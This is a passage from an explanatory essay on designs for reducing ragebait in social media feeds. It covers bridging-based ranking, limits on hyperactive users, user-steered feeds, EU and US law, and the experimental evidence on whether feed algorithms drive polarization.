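Here s is the weight on the survey. Suppose the question is "Do you want to see more posts like this?" and answers range from −1 to 1. In the first worked example, the calm explanation of tip-sharing scored 0.14 and the one-cent video 0.29. If the model predicts an answer of 0.3 for the calm post and −0.4 for the video, the two tie when s is about 0.21. With s at 0.5, the calm post scores 0.29 and the video 0.09. The viewer may still be just as likely to reply to the video, but the platform now has evidence that they would rather not have seen it.

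Researchers can test the idea without a prediction model by asking users about every post, as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* did with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A platform can't ask that many questions in a live feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, but it doesn't mention the answers being used in the score.

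Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. A reader who supports the waitress may still not want more posts like hers, because they are depressing. The same reader might answer more favorably if asked, "Was this worth your time?" People may also sincerely want to see the other party insulted, and a feed that follows their survey answers would then show them more insults. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who skip them, so the model can learn the preferences of an unrepresentative minority.

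*Twitter Thoughts For You* proposes a substitute that doesn't require asking users anything. Grok would judge whether the writer of each reply or quote post is happy that the original post exists, and the platform would penalise unhappy engagement or at least reward it less. The feed would then treat "thank you" differently from "you should be ashamed". This is another classifier, but it judges the audience's reaction rather than the author's purpose. However, it would have to identify the target of the anger in a reply, because the furious replies under the waitress's post are mostly about her manager.

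### Approval from both sides

Surveys and likes both favour the preferences of larger or more active groups. Bridging addresses this weakness by favouring posts that people from opposed groups all value. Aviv Ovadya proposed it for feeds in *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022). One system in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge estimated a post's bridging appeal from its wording, but the method can also work using only data on who approves of which posts.

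The best-known working example is Community Notes, X's programme in which volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Birdwatch*, the programme's original name. It uses matrix factorisation, a technique that explains a large table of ratings with a few hidden numbers for each rater and each note:

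predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

- μ is the general level of all ratings.
- i<sub>u</sub> is how generous rater u is.
- f<sub>u</sub> is the rater's viewpoint and f<sub>n</sub> is the note's slant. Their product is positive when the two agree and negative when they clash.
- i<sub>n</sub> is what remains: how much people like note n beyond what their viewpoints explain.

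The program estimates each rater's viewpoint without being given the rater's side. It starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the predicted ratings are as close as possible to the real ones, so raters who tend to agree end up with similar viewpoints. It also penalizes large numbers, five times as heavily for i<sub>n</sub> as for the viewpoint terms. It therefore attributes praise to the note itself only when shared viewpoint can't account for it. In the published method, a note generally needs an i<sub>n</sub> of at least 0.40 to count as helpful.

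The same formula could rank posts. In a hypothetical example, 100 people rate posts from 0 to 1. Ninety are from camp A, with a viewpoint of 1, and ten are from camp B, with a viewpoint of −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example sets μ at 0.4, treats all raters as equally generous and leaves out the penalties.

| Post | Rating from A | Rating from B | Plain average | Slant (f<sub>n</sub>) | Bridging score (i<sub>n</sub>) |
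|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm explanation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Attack on camp B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| One-cent video | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.30 |

For the attack, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 1.0 for camp A and 0.4 + 0.15 − 0.45 = 0.1 for camp B, which matches the ratings. The attack ranks first by plain average because camp A is so large. The calm explanation ranks first by a wide margin on bridging score, and the one-cent video ranks last because nobody in either camp likes it.

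The formula only works if the ratings express approval. If it used replies instead, the video would probably rank first, since it irritates both camps equally and prompts both to reply. Community Notes collects explicit ratings of helpfulness, while a feed mostly has clicks, replies and likes. Likes come closest to approval, but people see few posts from the other side and like even fewer, so the formula would often have little data to work with.

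Bridging can also be unfair to people with a good case. If waiters and diners rate the waitress's post at 0.9 and restaurant owners rate it at 0.2, it gets a bridging score of 0.15, the same as the attack on camp B. The formula doesn't account for who is right. This matters less for Community Notes, because raters judge whether a note helps and most posts never need one. In a feed, bridging could hold back any complaint against a group with enough members to lower its score.

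### Limiting the loudest accounts

The remaining design alters which users' behaviour counts. A small minority of users writes most posts. Pew Research Center estimated in *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults. Very active users also supply much of the data that a ranking model learns from, so the feed may partly reflect what they respond to.

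A platform can reduce the influence of its most frequent commenters without silencing them. Suppose one person leaves 200 comments a day while 50 others leave two each. That person accounts for two-thirds of the 300 comments. If the platform divides the weight of each comment by the square root of its author's daily total, the frequent commenter's comments have a combined weight of about 14 and everyone else's about 71, so the frequent commenter's share falls to a sixth. In a system like X's, which applies weights to predicted engagement, the platform would have to make the correction earlier, when it trains the model on past comments.

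Facebook considered something close to this under the name "Sparing Sharing". In The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported that the plan would have reduced the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured, especially material popular with the far right and the far left. Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, objected, citing a hypothetical Girl Scout troop that shares heavily to sell cookies. Zuckerberg eventually approved the plan but cut its strength by 80%. A rule that doesn't mention politics can evidently still cause a political argument if it mainly affects people with strong views.

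To limit extreme accounts rather than busy ones, a platform needs a way to tell which accounts are extreme. It could use the viewpoint numbers from bridging, but that would penalize people just for holding unusual opinions. It could instead count how many of an author's posts a classifier flags. X already does this for adult content. If it flags three of an account's latest five posts, it can apply the label to the whole account.

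The same rule would make a mediocre ragebait classifier much more reliable. The classifier in the first worked example caught 75% of ragebait and wrongly flagged about 2% of other posts. If its errors were independent, a three-in-five rule would catch about 90% of accounts that post only ragebait and wrongly flag fewer than one in 10,000 accounts that post none. The tipper, with forty nearly identical videos, would have little chance of escaping detection. In practice, the errors wouldn't be independent, because an account's posts are often similar. If the waitress writes about her stolen tips every week until she gets them back, a classifier that wrongly flags her first post will probably flag the next four.

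## The case for leaving the choice to users

A waitress writing her fifth weekly post about stolen tips might be angry on purpose. She wants her readers to be angry too, because a restaurant owner can ignore one furious employee more easily than a thousand furious customers. People who would leave the choice to users don't think a platform should weigh her anger against a tipper's, even if its classifier never made a mistake. They would let each reader decide how much of either to see.

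### What anger is good for

Philosophers disagree about whether anger is worth having. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) that anger nearly always includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, and that this suffering repairs nothing. She makes an exception for "transition-anger", the thought that something is outrageous and must not happen again. Amia Srinivasan replies in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger can be the right response to an injustice even when it does the angry person no good. She argues that telling victims to calm down for the sake of their cause inflicts a further injustice, because it makes them choose between responding rightly and getting results. A feed that demotes anger forces the same choice on users who post about injustices they have suffered, because they can reach more people only by sounding less angry.

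Anger also gets people to act. In *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008), Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears combined 182 effects from research on collective action. Feelings about an injustice, such as anger, predicted action better than merely judging something to be unfair, though many of the studies measured willingness to act rather than action. In *The Upside of Outrage* (2018), Spring, Cameron and Cikara argued that psychologists had focused on the costs of outrage and neglected how it can help groups with a grievance.

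Amplifying angry replies may make them less valuable. Sawaoka and Monin (2018) found in *The Paradox of Viral Outrage* that people admired a single angry reply to an offensive post, but the same reply looked more like bullying when it was one of many, and readers began to sympathise with the offender. This is a reason to limit pile-ons, but it doesn't show that a platform can identify which anger deserves an audience.

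Protest often works by provocation. In 1955, Mamie Till-Mobley held an open-casket funeral for her 14-year-old son Emmett, whom white men had murdered in Mississippi, and *Jet* magazine published photographs of his body. She meant the photographs to draw attention to what the killers had done, and they were certain to anger readers, so they come close to the definition of ragebait. They differ from the one-cent video because the wrong was real and attention was a means of fighting it. Even a classifier that identified intentions perfectly would need this information to tell the two apart. A platform could exempt true reports of real wrongs, but its staff would then have to decide which wrongs were real, often while the facts were still in dispute.

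### Who draws the line

Meta has relaxed its own moderation considerably. Joel Kaplan, who had objected to Facebook's "Sparing Sharing" plan, announced the change on 7 January 2025 in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. He wrote that Meta had been "over-enforcing our rules" and that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Automated systems would now look mainly for illegal material and severe violations such as terrorism and fraud, and Meta would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. Kaplan also wrote that Meta was demoting too many posts because its systems predicted they might break a rule. It would drop most of those demotions and require more confidence for the rest. It would also recommend more political content and give users more ways to control how much of it they saw.

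EFF (2025), a US digital-rights group, welcomed the admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes and hoped the lighter rules would apply to more than "hot-button U.S. political topics".

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Kaplan's estimate implied 80 to 90%, so Meta seems to make somewhat fewer mistakes per action, although about one action in eleven on Facebook is still wrong. But a company can raise its precision by acting only on the clearest cases. Social Media Today made a similar point when Meta's proactive action against bullying fell by 20%, noting that Meta will make fewer mistakes if it removes far less.

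The effect on users is disputed. In AFP's *Watchdog* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reports that threats against US lawmakers rose after the change, along with racist and gendered abuse. A Meta spokesman replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". Both could be right, because abuse aimed at politicians can rise sharply without changing an average across billions of posts, and Meta measures prevalence against its own rules, which it had just relaxed.

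Part of the objection to central control is the scale of its errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts people produced in a quarter, or up to 100 million per 100 billion posts. A bug also briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025. When a company applies one system to everybody, users cannot avoid its faults by switching to another.

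A government can apply a similar category much more broadly. On 22 September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a two-month campaign against the "malicious incitement of negative emotions". *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'* (Wang, 2025) lists four targets: inciting extreme antagonism between groups, promoting fear and anxiety, stoking online violence and hostility, and exaggerating pessimism. Inspectors were to check recommendations, rankings and comments, according to Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments*.

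The word "malicious" makes this a test of intent, as the definition of ragebait does. China Media Project asked how anyone would distinguish ordinary negativity from incitement. The waitress's posts would probably have been flagged. Global Voices (2025) reported in *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* that a widely shared list of flagged topics included family trauma and mockery of "bizarre bosses".

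On the first day of the crackdown, Zhang Xuefeng, an education influencer with 65 million followers, lost all his accounts. The authorities gave no reason, but Wang thinks it was probably his frequent talk about how hard it is for graduates to find jobs. Zhang got his accounts back a month later, again without explanation, and told viewers in his first livestream that every university major "has great potential". Wang reports that platforms throttled or deleted posts indiscriminately. They had good reason to be overzealous, because the criteria were vague and the regulator had announced penalties against three of them that same month, according to Dawn's *China says combating ‘malicious’ content in 2-month social media crackdown*.

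A company that demotes ragebait in a country with independent courts and rival apps is in a very different position from Chinese platforms, which answer to a one-party state. But the comparison still shows how broadly the category can be applied. A truthful post about unemployment can count as spreading anxiety, because unemployment makes people anxious. And once a company has built a way to reduce the reach of angry posts across a whole country, officials can ask the company to use it.

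Zhang at least knew he had been banned, but people can't appeal a demotion they don't know about. X's downloadable file of visibility labels partly solves this, but X first offered it only to a random test group of accounts at least a year old, according to the anonymous blog onyxdigital (2026) in *X's Reply-spam it's limited, you deserve to know why*.

### Feeds that users steer

Mike Masnick argued in *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019) that social networks should work more like email, with many companies offering competing filters for the same messages. Bluesky, a network that looks much like Twitter, comes close to this. Since 2023, anyone has been able to publish a feed there. The feed's creator runs a program that returns an ordered list of post identifiers, and the app fetches and displays the posts. Users subscribe to the feeds they like and switch between them.

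Bluesky also lets outsiders run labelling services. A volunteer group could label ragebait, and each subscriber could then hide the labelled posts, put a warning on them or ignore the labels. The group would still need a classifier or volunteers to label posts by hand, and it would still misjudge some people like the waitress. But its mistakes would affect only the feeds of people who had chosen to subscribe, and they could unsubscribe.

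Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a finer control for X, which they describe in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, including tradition, achievement and caring. GPT-4o reads each post and scores how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system adds up:

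score = Σ (user's weight for a value × strength of that value in the post)

On 4,562 posts that people had already rated, GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while an individual rater's scores differed from the other raters' average by 1.07.

The following example uses invented scores for three posts and two readers. Reader A sets "equality" to 1 and "power" to −1. Reader B sets only "respect" to 1. The researchers define "respect" as avoiding upsetting or harming other people.

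| | Equality | Power | Respect | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm explanation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Waitress's complaint | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| One-cent video | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Reader A cares about justice and gets the waitress's angry post first, without anyone at X having to decide whether her anger is warranted. Reader B's feed has a problem because the scale has no negative numbers. A post that goes against a value gets the same 0 as a post unrelated to it. The complaint and the video therefore tie, and the system keeps tied posts in X's original order. If X had ranked the video higher, it would stay above the complaint. B could fix this by turning "power" down, but would first have to work out that this setting was the cause.

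Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested the system on people's own X feeds. In the first experiment, 141 participants saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, one in X's order and one that ranked posts by a value the participant held strongly. They correctly identified the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. "Respect" was the only value with a rate below 50%, at 47%. It came up only 17 times, so the result may be due to chance, but it's also the value closest to a wish for less provocation.

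In the second experiment, 250 people set sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who moved several recognised it 62% of the time. Moving more sliders than that didn't reduce recognition much further. Some participants who could move all 19 complained of too many options.

These results show that people can notice the sliders' effects. Participants may not have preferred the feeds they recognised, though, and each used the system in a single session, so nobody knows whether they would have kept using it. The system could also reorder only posts that X's engagement-based ranking had already selected.

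### The effort of steering

Users can steer an ordinary feed a little by ignoring what they dislike. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a mathematical model to analyse how hard this is. In the model, people decide deliberately whether to open something, but impulse determines how long they stay, and the algorithm tries to maximise that time.

Suppose provocative videos hold a user's attention for 60 seconds and calm ones for 20. Even a user who opens every calm video must refuse more than two-thirds of the provocative ones before recommending calm videos gets the platform more viewing time. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only to users who plan far enough ahead, and the algorithm steers what the rest watch.

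Shirali finds that even a small signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click, can make the job much easier. A "not interested" button provides such a signal, but it helps only if the platform acts on it. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) found that YouTube's version prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations.

People seldom use feed controls. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *Compass* that users overlook or forget them, and that only a small fraction build a custom feed on platforms that allow it. Their solution is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that automates much of the work of controlling a feed. A user writes a preference such as "science facts" and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". Compass compares upcoming videos with the preference, using each video's description and three still images, and asks the user about uncertain cases while they scroll. It also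 suggests new preferences, for example after the user dislikes a video.

Compass removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference. If fewer than 6% of videos in a 48-hour period match a "See More" preference, it searches for matching videos and simulates watching and liking them in a background tab, so that YouTube's algorithm learns to recommend more of them. If that doesn't work, Compass inserts videos into the feed directly.

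Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people over ten days, with up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used the full system, and seven used a version that filtered and adjusted the feed when they created a preference but then left them to revise that preference and request further adjustments on their own.

| Average per person | Full Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions to preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
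| Share of feed matching "See More" preferences | 49% | 20% |
| Share of viewing time on those videos | 59% | 21% |

The seven people with the manual version made one revision between them, and one of them forgot the system existed. Both groups found their version easy to use. The researchers recruited students and acquaintances, mostly aged 18 to 24, and call their results suggestive. Part of the difference also follows directly from the design, because Compass inserted 107 matching videos into people's feeds.

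The "Avoid" preferences matter more for ragebait, and the groups didn't differ significantly on them. That is unsurprising because both versions hid matching videos, which also means the study can't show how well hiding works compared with an ordinary feed. Barua and colleagues also say that their matching method may miss preferences about a video's style or intent. A user could probably avoid videos about tipping, but it would be much harder to avoid videos by people who only pretend to despise waiters. User control therefore doesn't remove the problem of detecting ragebait.

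### Echo chambers and other people's feeds

People who can choose the values in their feed may filter out everyone who disagrees with them or ask for more contempt towards the other side. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far one person's settings can differ from the population's, so that nobody can completely mute a competing value. They also suggest adding bridging, so that some posts with unfamiliar values still get through. Both ideas seem sensible, but someone has to set the limits, which brings back a weaker form of the central power that user control was supposed to avoid.

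Defenders of user choice can fairly answer that engagement-based ranking already personalises feeds, using behaviour that people may regret. If users' own settings put them in a bubble, they can at least inspect and change those settings.

The case for user choice is weaker on defaults. If one reader in twenty turns on a ragebait filter, a creator who posts ragebait loses about 5% of his audience and keeps most of his income. That is no problem if the other nineteen have chosen to watch him, but most of them have probably never opened the settings, so the platform has in effect chosen for them.

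User control also protects only the person who uses it. If the waitress were lying, her employer would still get the angry phone calls, whatever feed he had chosen for himself.

### What the law demands

The European Union's Digital Services Act supports user choice, but it also makes platforms responsible for the effects of their feeds. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use and why those criteria matter. Platforms that offer several ways to order the feed must let users switch easily at any time. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that does not use profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict someone's interests.

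A feed that doesn't profile the reader can still promote inflammatory posts. For example, a feed that ranked posts by their total number of replies would use no profile, and it might well put the one-cent video first.

*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) recounts how Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, took Meta to court because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that making people choose again every time they opened the app caused "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy. It ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to find. Meta made the changes in January 2026, although about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

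On 10 March 2026, in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, at €100,000 a day. The court found it plausible that Instagram users understand that a small "v" next to "For You" opens a menu. The appeal dealt mainly with urgency and penalties, because Meta had withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it broke the law and planned to contest that finding in separate proceedings. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court on procedural grounds.

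Fabbri asks whether people will use their new control. The European Commission apparently doesn't know either, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research into, among other things, how often people switch to a feed without profiling.

Article 17 of the Act requires a platform that demotes someone's post to give them "a clear and specific statement of reasons". The Act's preamble explicitly includes shadow banning, which means restricting a user without their knowledge. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court found that X had broken this rule when it restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher. Platforms must also say whether they used automated detection, but onyxdigital points out that they needn't explain how the classifier works.

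The duty to explain applies when a platform acts on a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. If a platform wrote a rule against ragebait and demoted the waitress's post under it, it would owe her an explanation. If it instead used the same classifier's output as one of hundreds of signals in its ranking score, it could argue that it had merely ranked her post. A platform may therefore have less to explain if it demotes ragebait without openly treating it as an offence.

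Articles 34 and 35, however, require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, including risks to civic debate and elections, so a platform can't simply leave everything to its users. On 6 November 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly met these requirements. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called it their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The finding concerns videos about sadness, self-harm and body image rather than ragebait, and TikTok can still respond before a final decision. The reasoning could also apply to ragebait, though, because the Commission objects to a feed that shows people more of whatever they interact with. A separate inquiry into how X manages the risks of its recommender system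 was still open in August 2026.

In the United States, the Constitution mostly protects the platform's choice. Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, and that a state may not interfere just to create what it regards as a better balance of views. A company that writes a standard against ragebait and demotes posts under it therefore has a strong claim to constitutional protection.

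The Supreme Court majority in Moody v. NetChoice left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". A feed that only predicts replies may have a weaker claim to protection than one that demotes ragebait on principle. In September 2025, a federal appeals court largely refused to block a California law restricting personalised feeds for minors, partly because whether an algorithm is expressive depends on how it works. A law requiring platforms to offer a feed without profiling would raise the same question.

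The Florida and Texas laws would also have made platforms give users reasons for removing their posts. The Supreme Court didn't decide whether a state can require that. American users have no general federal right to an explanation like the one in Article 17.

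## The case that ranking is not the main cause of hostility

Sceptics doubt that feeds cause most of the hostility that classifiers, new ranking weights and user controls are meant to reduce. Diners and waiters quarrelled over tips long before smartphones, and Democrats and Republicans have reasons to dislike each other that didn't come from social media. If feeds mostly reflect such conflicts, demoting inflammatory content will spare people some irritation but won't make them noticeably less hostile.

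Meta has an interest in this view. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that there was "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". The word "alone" makes the claim easier to defend, since few critics think Facebook is the only cause. But Clegg was summarising work by academics who took no money from Meta, and their results are the main evidence for this view.

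### Three experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 US presidential election, outside academics and Meta researchers altered the feeds of consenting users from late September to late December. They then compared these users' survey answers with those of people whose feeds they hadn't changed. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication.

The first experiment replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both,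 but on Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Their feelings towards the other party didn't change significantly.

Facebook's algorithm had been showing people more incivility than a plain timeline would have, as its critics suspected, yet removing it had no detectable effect on polarization. But the experiment changed a lot at once. Less incivility might make people less hostile, while more political content makes them more hostile. Andrew Guess, the lead author, told Grossmann (2023), in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, that the net effect of so many changes was hard to predict.

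The second experiment, which also involved about 23,000 Facebook users, removed reshares. These are other people's posts that a user passes on, and they are a main way posts go viral. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), the same team reported no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions. People without reshares saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about current events, because reshares had brought them more trustworthy than untrustworthy news.

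For the third experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. Among 23,377 users, the share of the feed from like-minded sources fell from 54% to 36%. None of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, changed measurably. A small sample can't explain this, since the experiment could have detected a change in affective polarization of about 0.02 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.)

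But the third experiment hardly reduced hostile content. The average person in the control group saw 267 posts a day, about eight of them uncivil. People with the altered feed still saw about seven. Removing one uncivil post a day is a weak test of whether such posts make people hostile.

### Why attitudes might not have moved

Part of the explanation may be that feeds contain little politics. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, and people also hear about politics from friends and television. Guess told Grossmann that television seems to have stronger political effects than social media, and that Americans spend far more time watching it. Nyhan and colleagues add that persuasion is always difficult, perhaps especially during a bitter election campaign.

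Other explanations allow for the possibility that feeds did harm earlier. Some participants had used Facebook for more than a decade, and three months with a different feed may not reverse the effects of that use. Neil Malhotra, another member of the team, says in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that social media's role in increasing polarization is "potentially overstated", but that it may have created polarization in the past.

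The surveys may also have asked the wrong questions. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that general attitudes often stay the same even when people's experiences change. Someone who stops seeing ragebait, for example, might have a more pleasant evening and still rate the other party at 20 out of 100. An internal Facebook study with a larger sample also found that big changes to the algorithm didn't affect users' well-being, and the researchers suggested asking about specific experiences instead.

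Experiments on individuals can also miss effects on society as a whole, which is the main objection in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025). Suppose politicians insult each other more because insults spread well online. Volunteers with a calmer feed will still hear the insults on the evening news, and so will the control group. Comparing the two groups would not detect this effect, even if the ranking had made the whole country angrier.

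### Facebook's emergency measures

A more specific objection is that the control group may not have seen Facebook's normal feed. During the experiments, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Part of that difference may therefore have come from the emergency measures rather than Facebook's normal ranking. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

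Guess and colleagues had conceded in their paper that replacing Facebook's usual ranking with something other than a chronological feed might have produced different results. That concession doesn't cover a change to the usual ranking itself halfway through the experiment. The dispute continued in an exchange with Sandra González-Bailón, another of the project's lead academics. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* returns to the emergency measures and objects more generally to academics relying on a platform's own classifiers, because other researchers then can't replicate the findings. The academics' control over the analysis partly answers these objections, but it didn't give outsiders a record of when the ranking changed. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

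The objection weakens the finding about untrustworthy news more than the finding about hostility. The comparison between randomly chosen groups was still fair for those three months. But the control group may have had a milder feed than usual, particularly after the election, when Nyhan and colleagues measured attitudes. The results are therefore weaker evidence about Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month. The emergency measures also seem to have changed what millions of people saw within weeks, which is evidence against the view that ranking is powerless.

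### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments could only take the algorithm away from people who already had it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both removing it and adding it. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users of X, 76% of whom used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. They randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X wasn't involved, so they relied mostly on participants to report whether they had complied, and about 85% said they mostly or always had. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

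The table gives the change, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
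| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Switching the algorithm on moved political opinion to the right, but switching it off didn't move it back. The second comparison had about three times as many participants, so a smaller sample doesn't explain its lack of significant effects.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations. Some people who were new to the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. At the end of the experiment, those chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who had used the algorithm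 for years had presumably followed such accounts long before, so turning it off left much of its influence in place.

Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed differ from those who kept the default, for example in how much they like to be in control. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, and the difference in results between the groups remained, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

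These results weaken the sceptics' argument from the Meta experiments. If an algorithm's effects can outlast the algorithm, finding no change after switching it off doesn't show that it never had an effect.

Gauthier and colleagues found that people's opinions shifted, but they found no significant effect in either direction on affective polarization, or dislike of the other party. Both estimates were below 0.005 standard deviations on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization. This supports the sceptics on the question that matters most for ragebait, because the result comes from adding an engagement-based feed rather than removing one. Seven weeks may be too short to change such settled feelings, though. The algorithm may also affect what people believe about others' hostility rather than their own. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* describes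 an experiment in which people with an engagement-based feed overestimated partisan animosity.

### A network of simulated users

Outsiders can't redesign a whole social network to test the effects, so for *Can We Fix Social Media?* Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a small one. It had 500 users, each with an age, income, party and interests based on a real respondent to a US election survey. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, generated each user's actions. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from other accounts.

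The users soon sorted themselves by party, with about 92% of follows going to someone on the same side. A tenth of the users attracted at least three-quarters of the followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems may come from the basic structure of social media, in which people repost what they react to and these reposts shape whom others follow. Their basic version doesn't quite establish this, because half of each feed consisted of posts selected for their popularity, which is a simple form of engagement-based ranking. A version that showed that half in chronological order provides better evidence. It spread attention much more evenly, but users still followed their own side, and the link between partisanship and influence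 grew stronger. A version that favoured bridging posts weakened that link and raised the share of follows across party lines from about 8% to 13%, though it also concentrated attention on fewer posts.

A simulation like this can show that a few simple rules are enough to produce a pattern, but not that the same rules produce it on X or Facebook. Language models may exaggerate how partisans behave, since they have learned from what people write about partisans as well as from what partisans write. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns with two other models, but those models could share the same bias. The study also measured who followed and reposted whom, not hostility, so its results can't show whether real people would feel warmer towards the other party after a change in ranking.

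*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared a simulation of 13,835 users reading real posts from X with a similar experiment on people. In both, adding verified news to feeds increased engagement with news, and by a similar amount relative to how much news the researchers added. This makes simulations more credible as a cheap way to compare designs before trying them on people, although clicking on news is much easier to simulate than a decline in hatred.

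### A small audience for the worst content

Demotion would also achieve little if most people hardly ever saw harmful posts. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on false and extremist content and concludes that the average person sees very little of it. About 6% of YouTube users accounted for 80% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious websites around the 2016 election.

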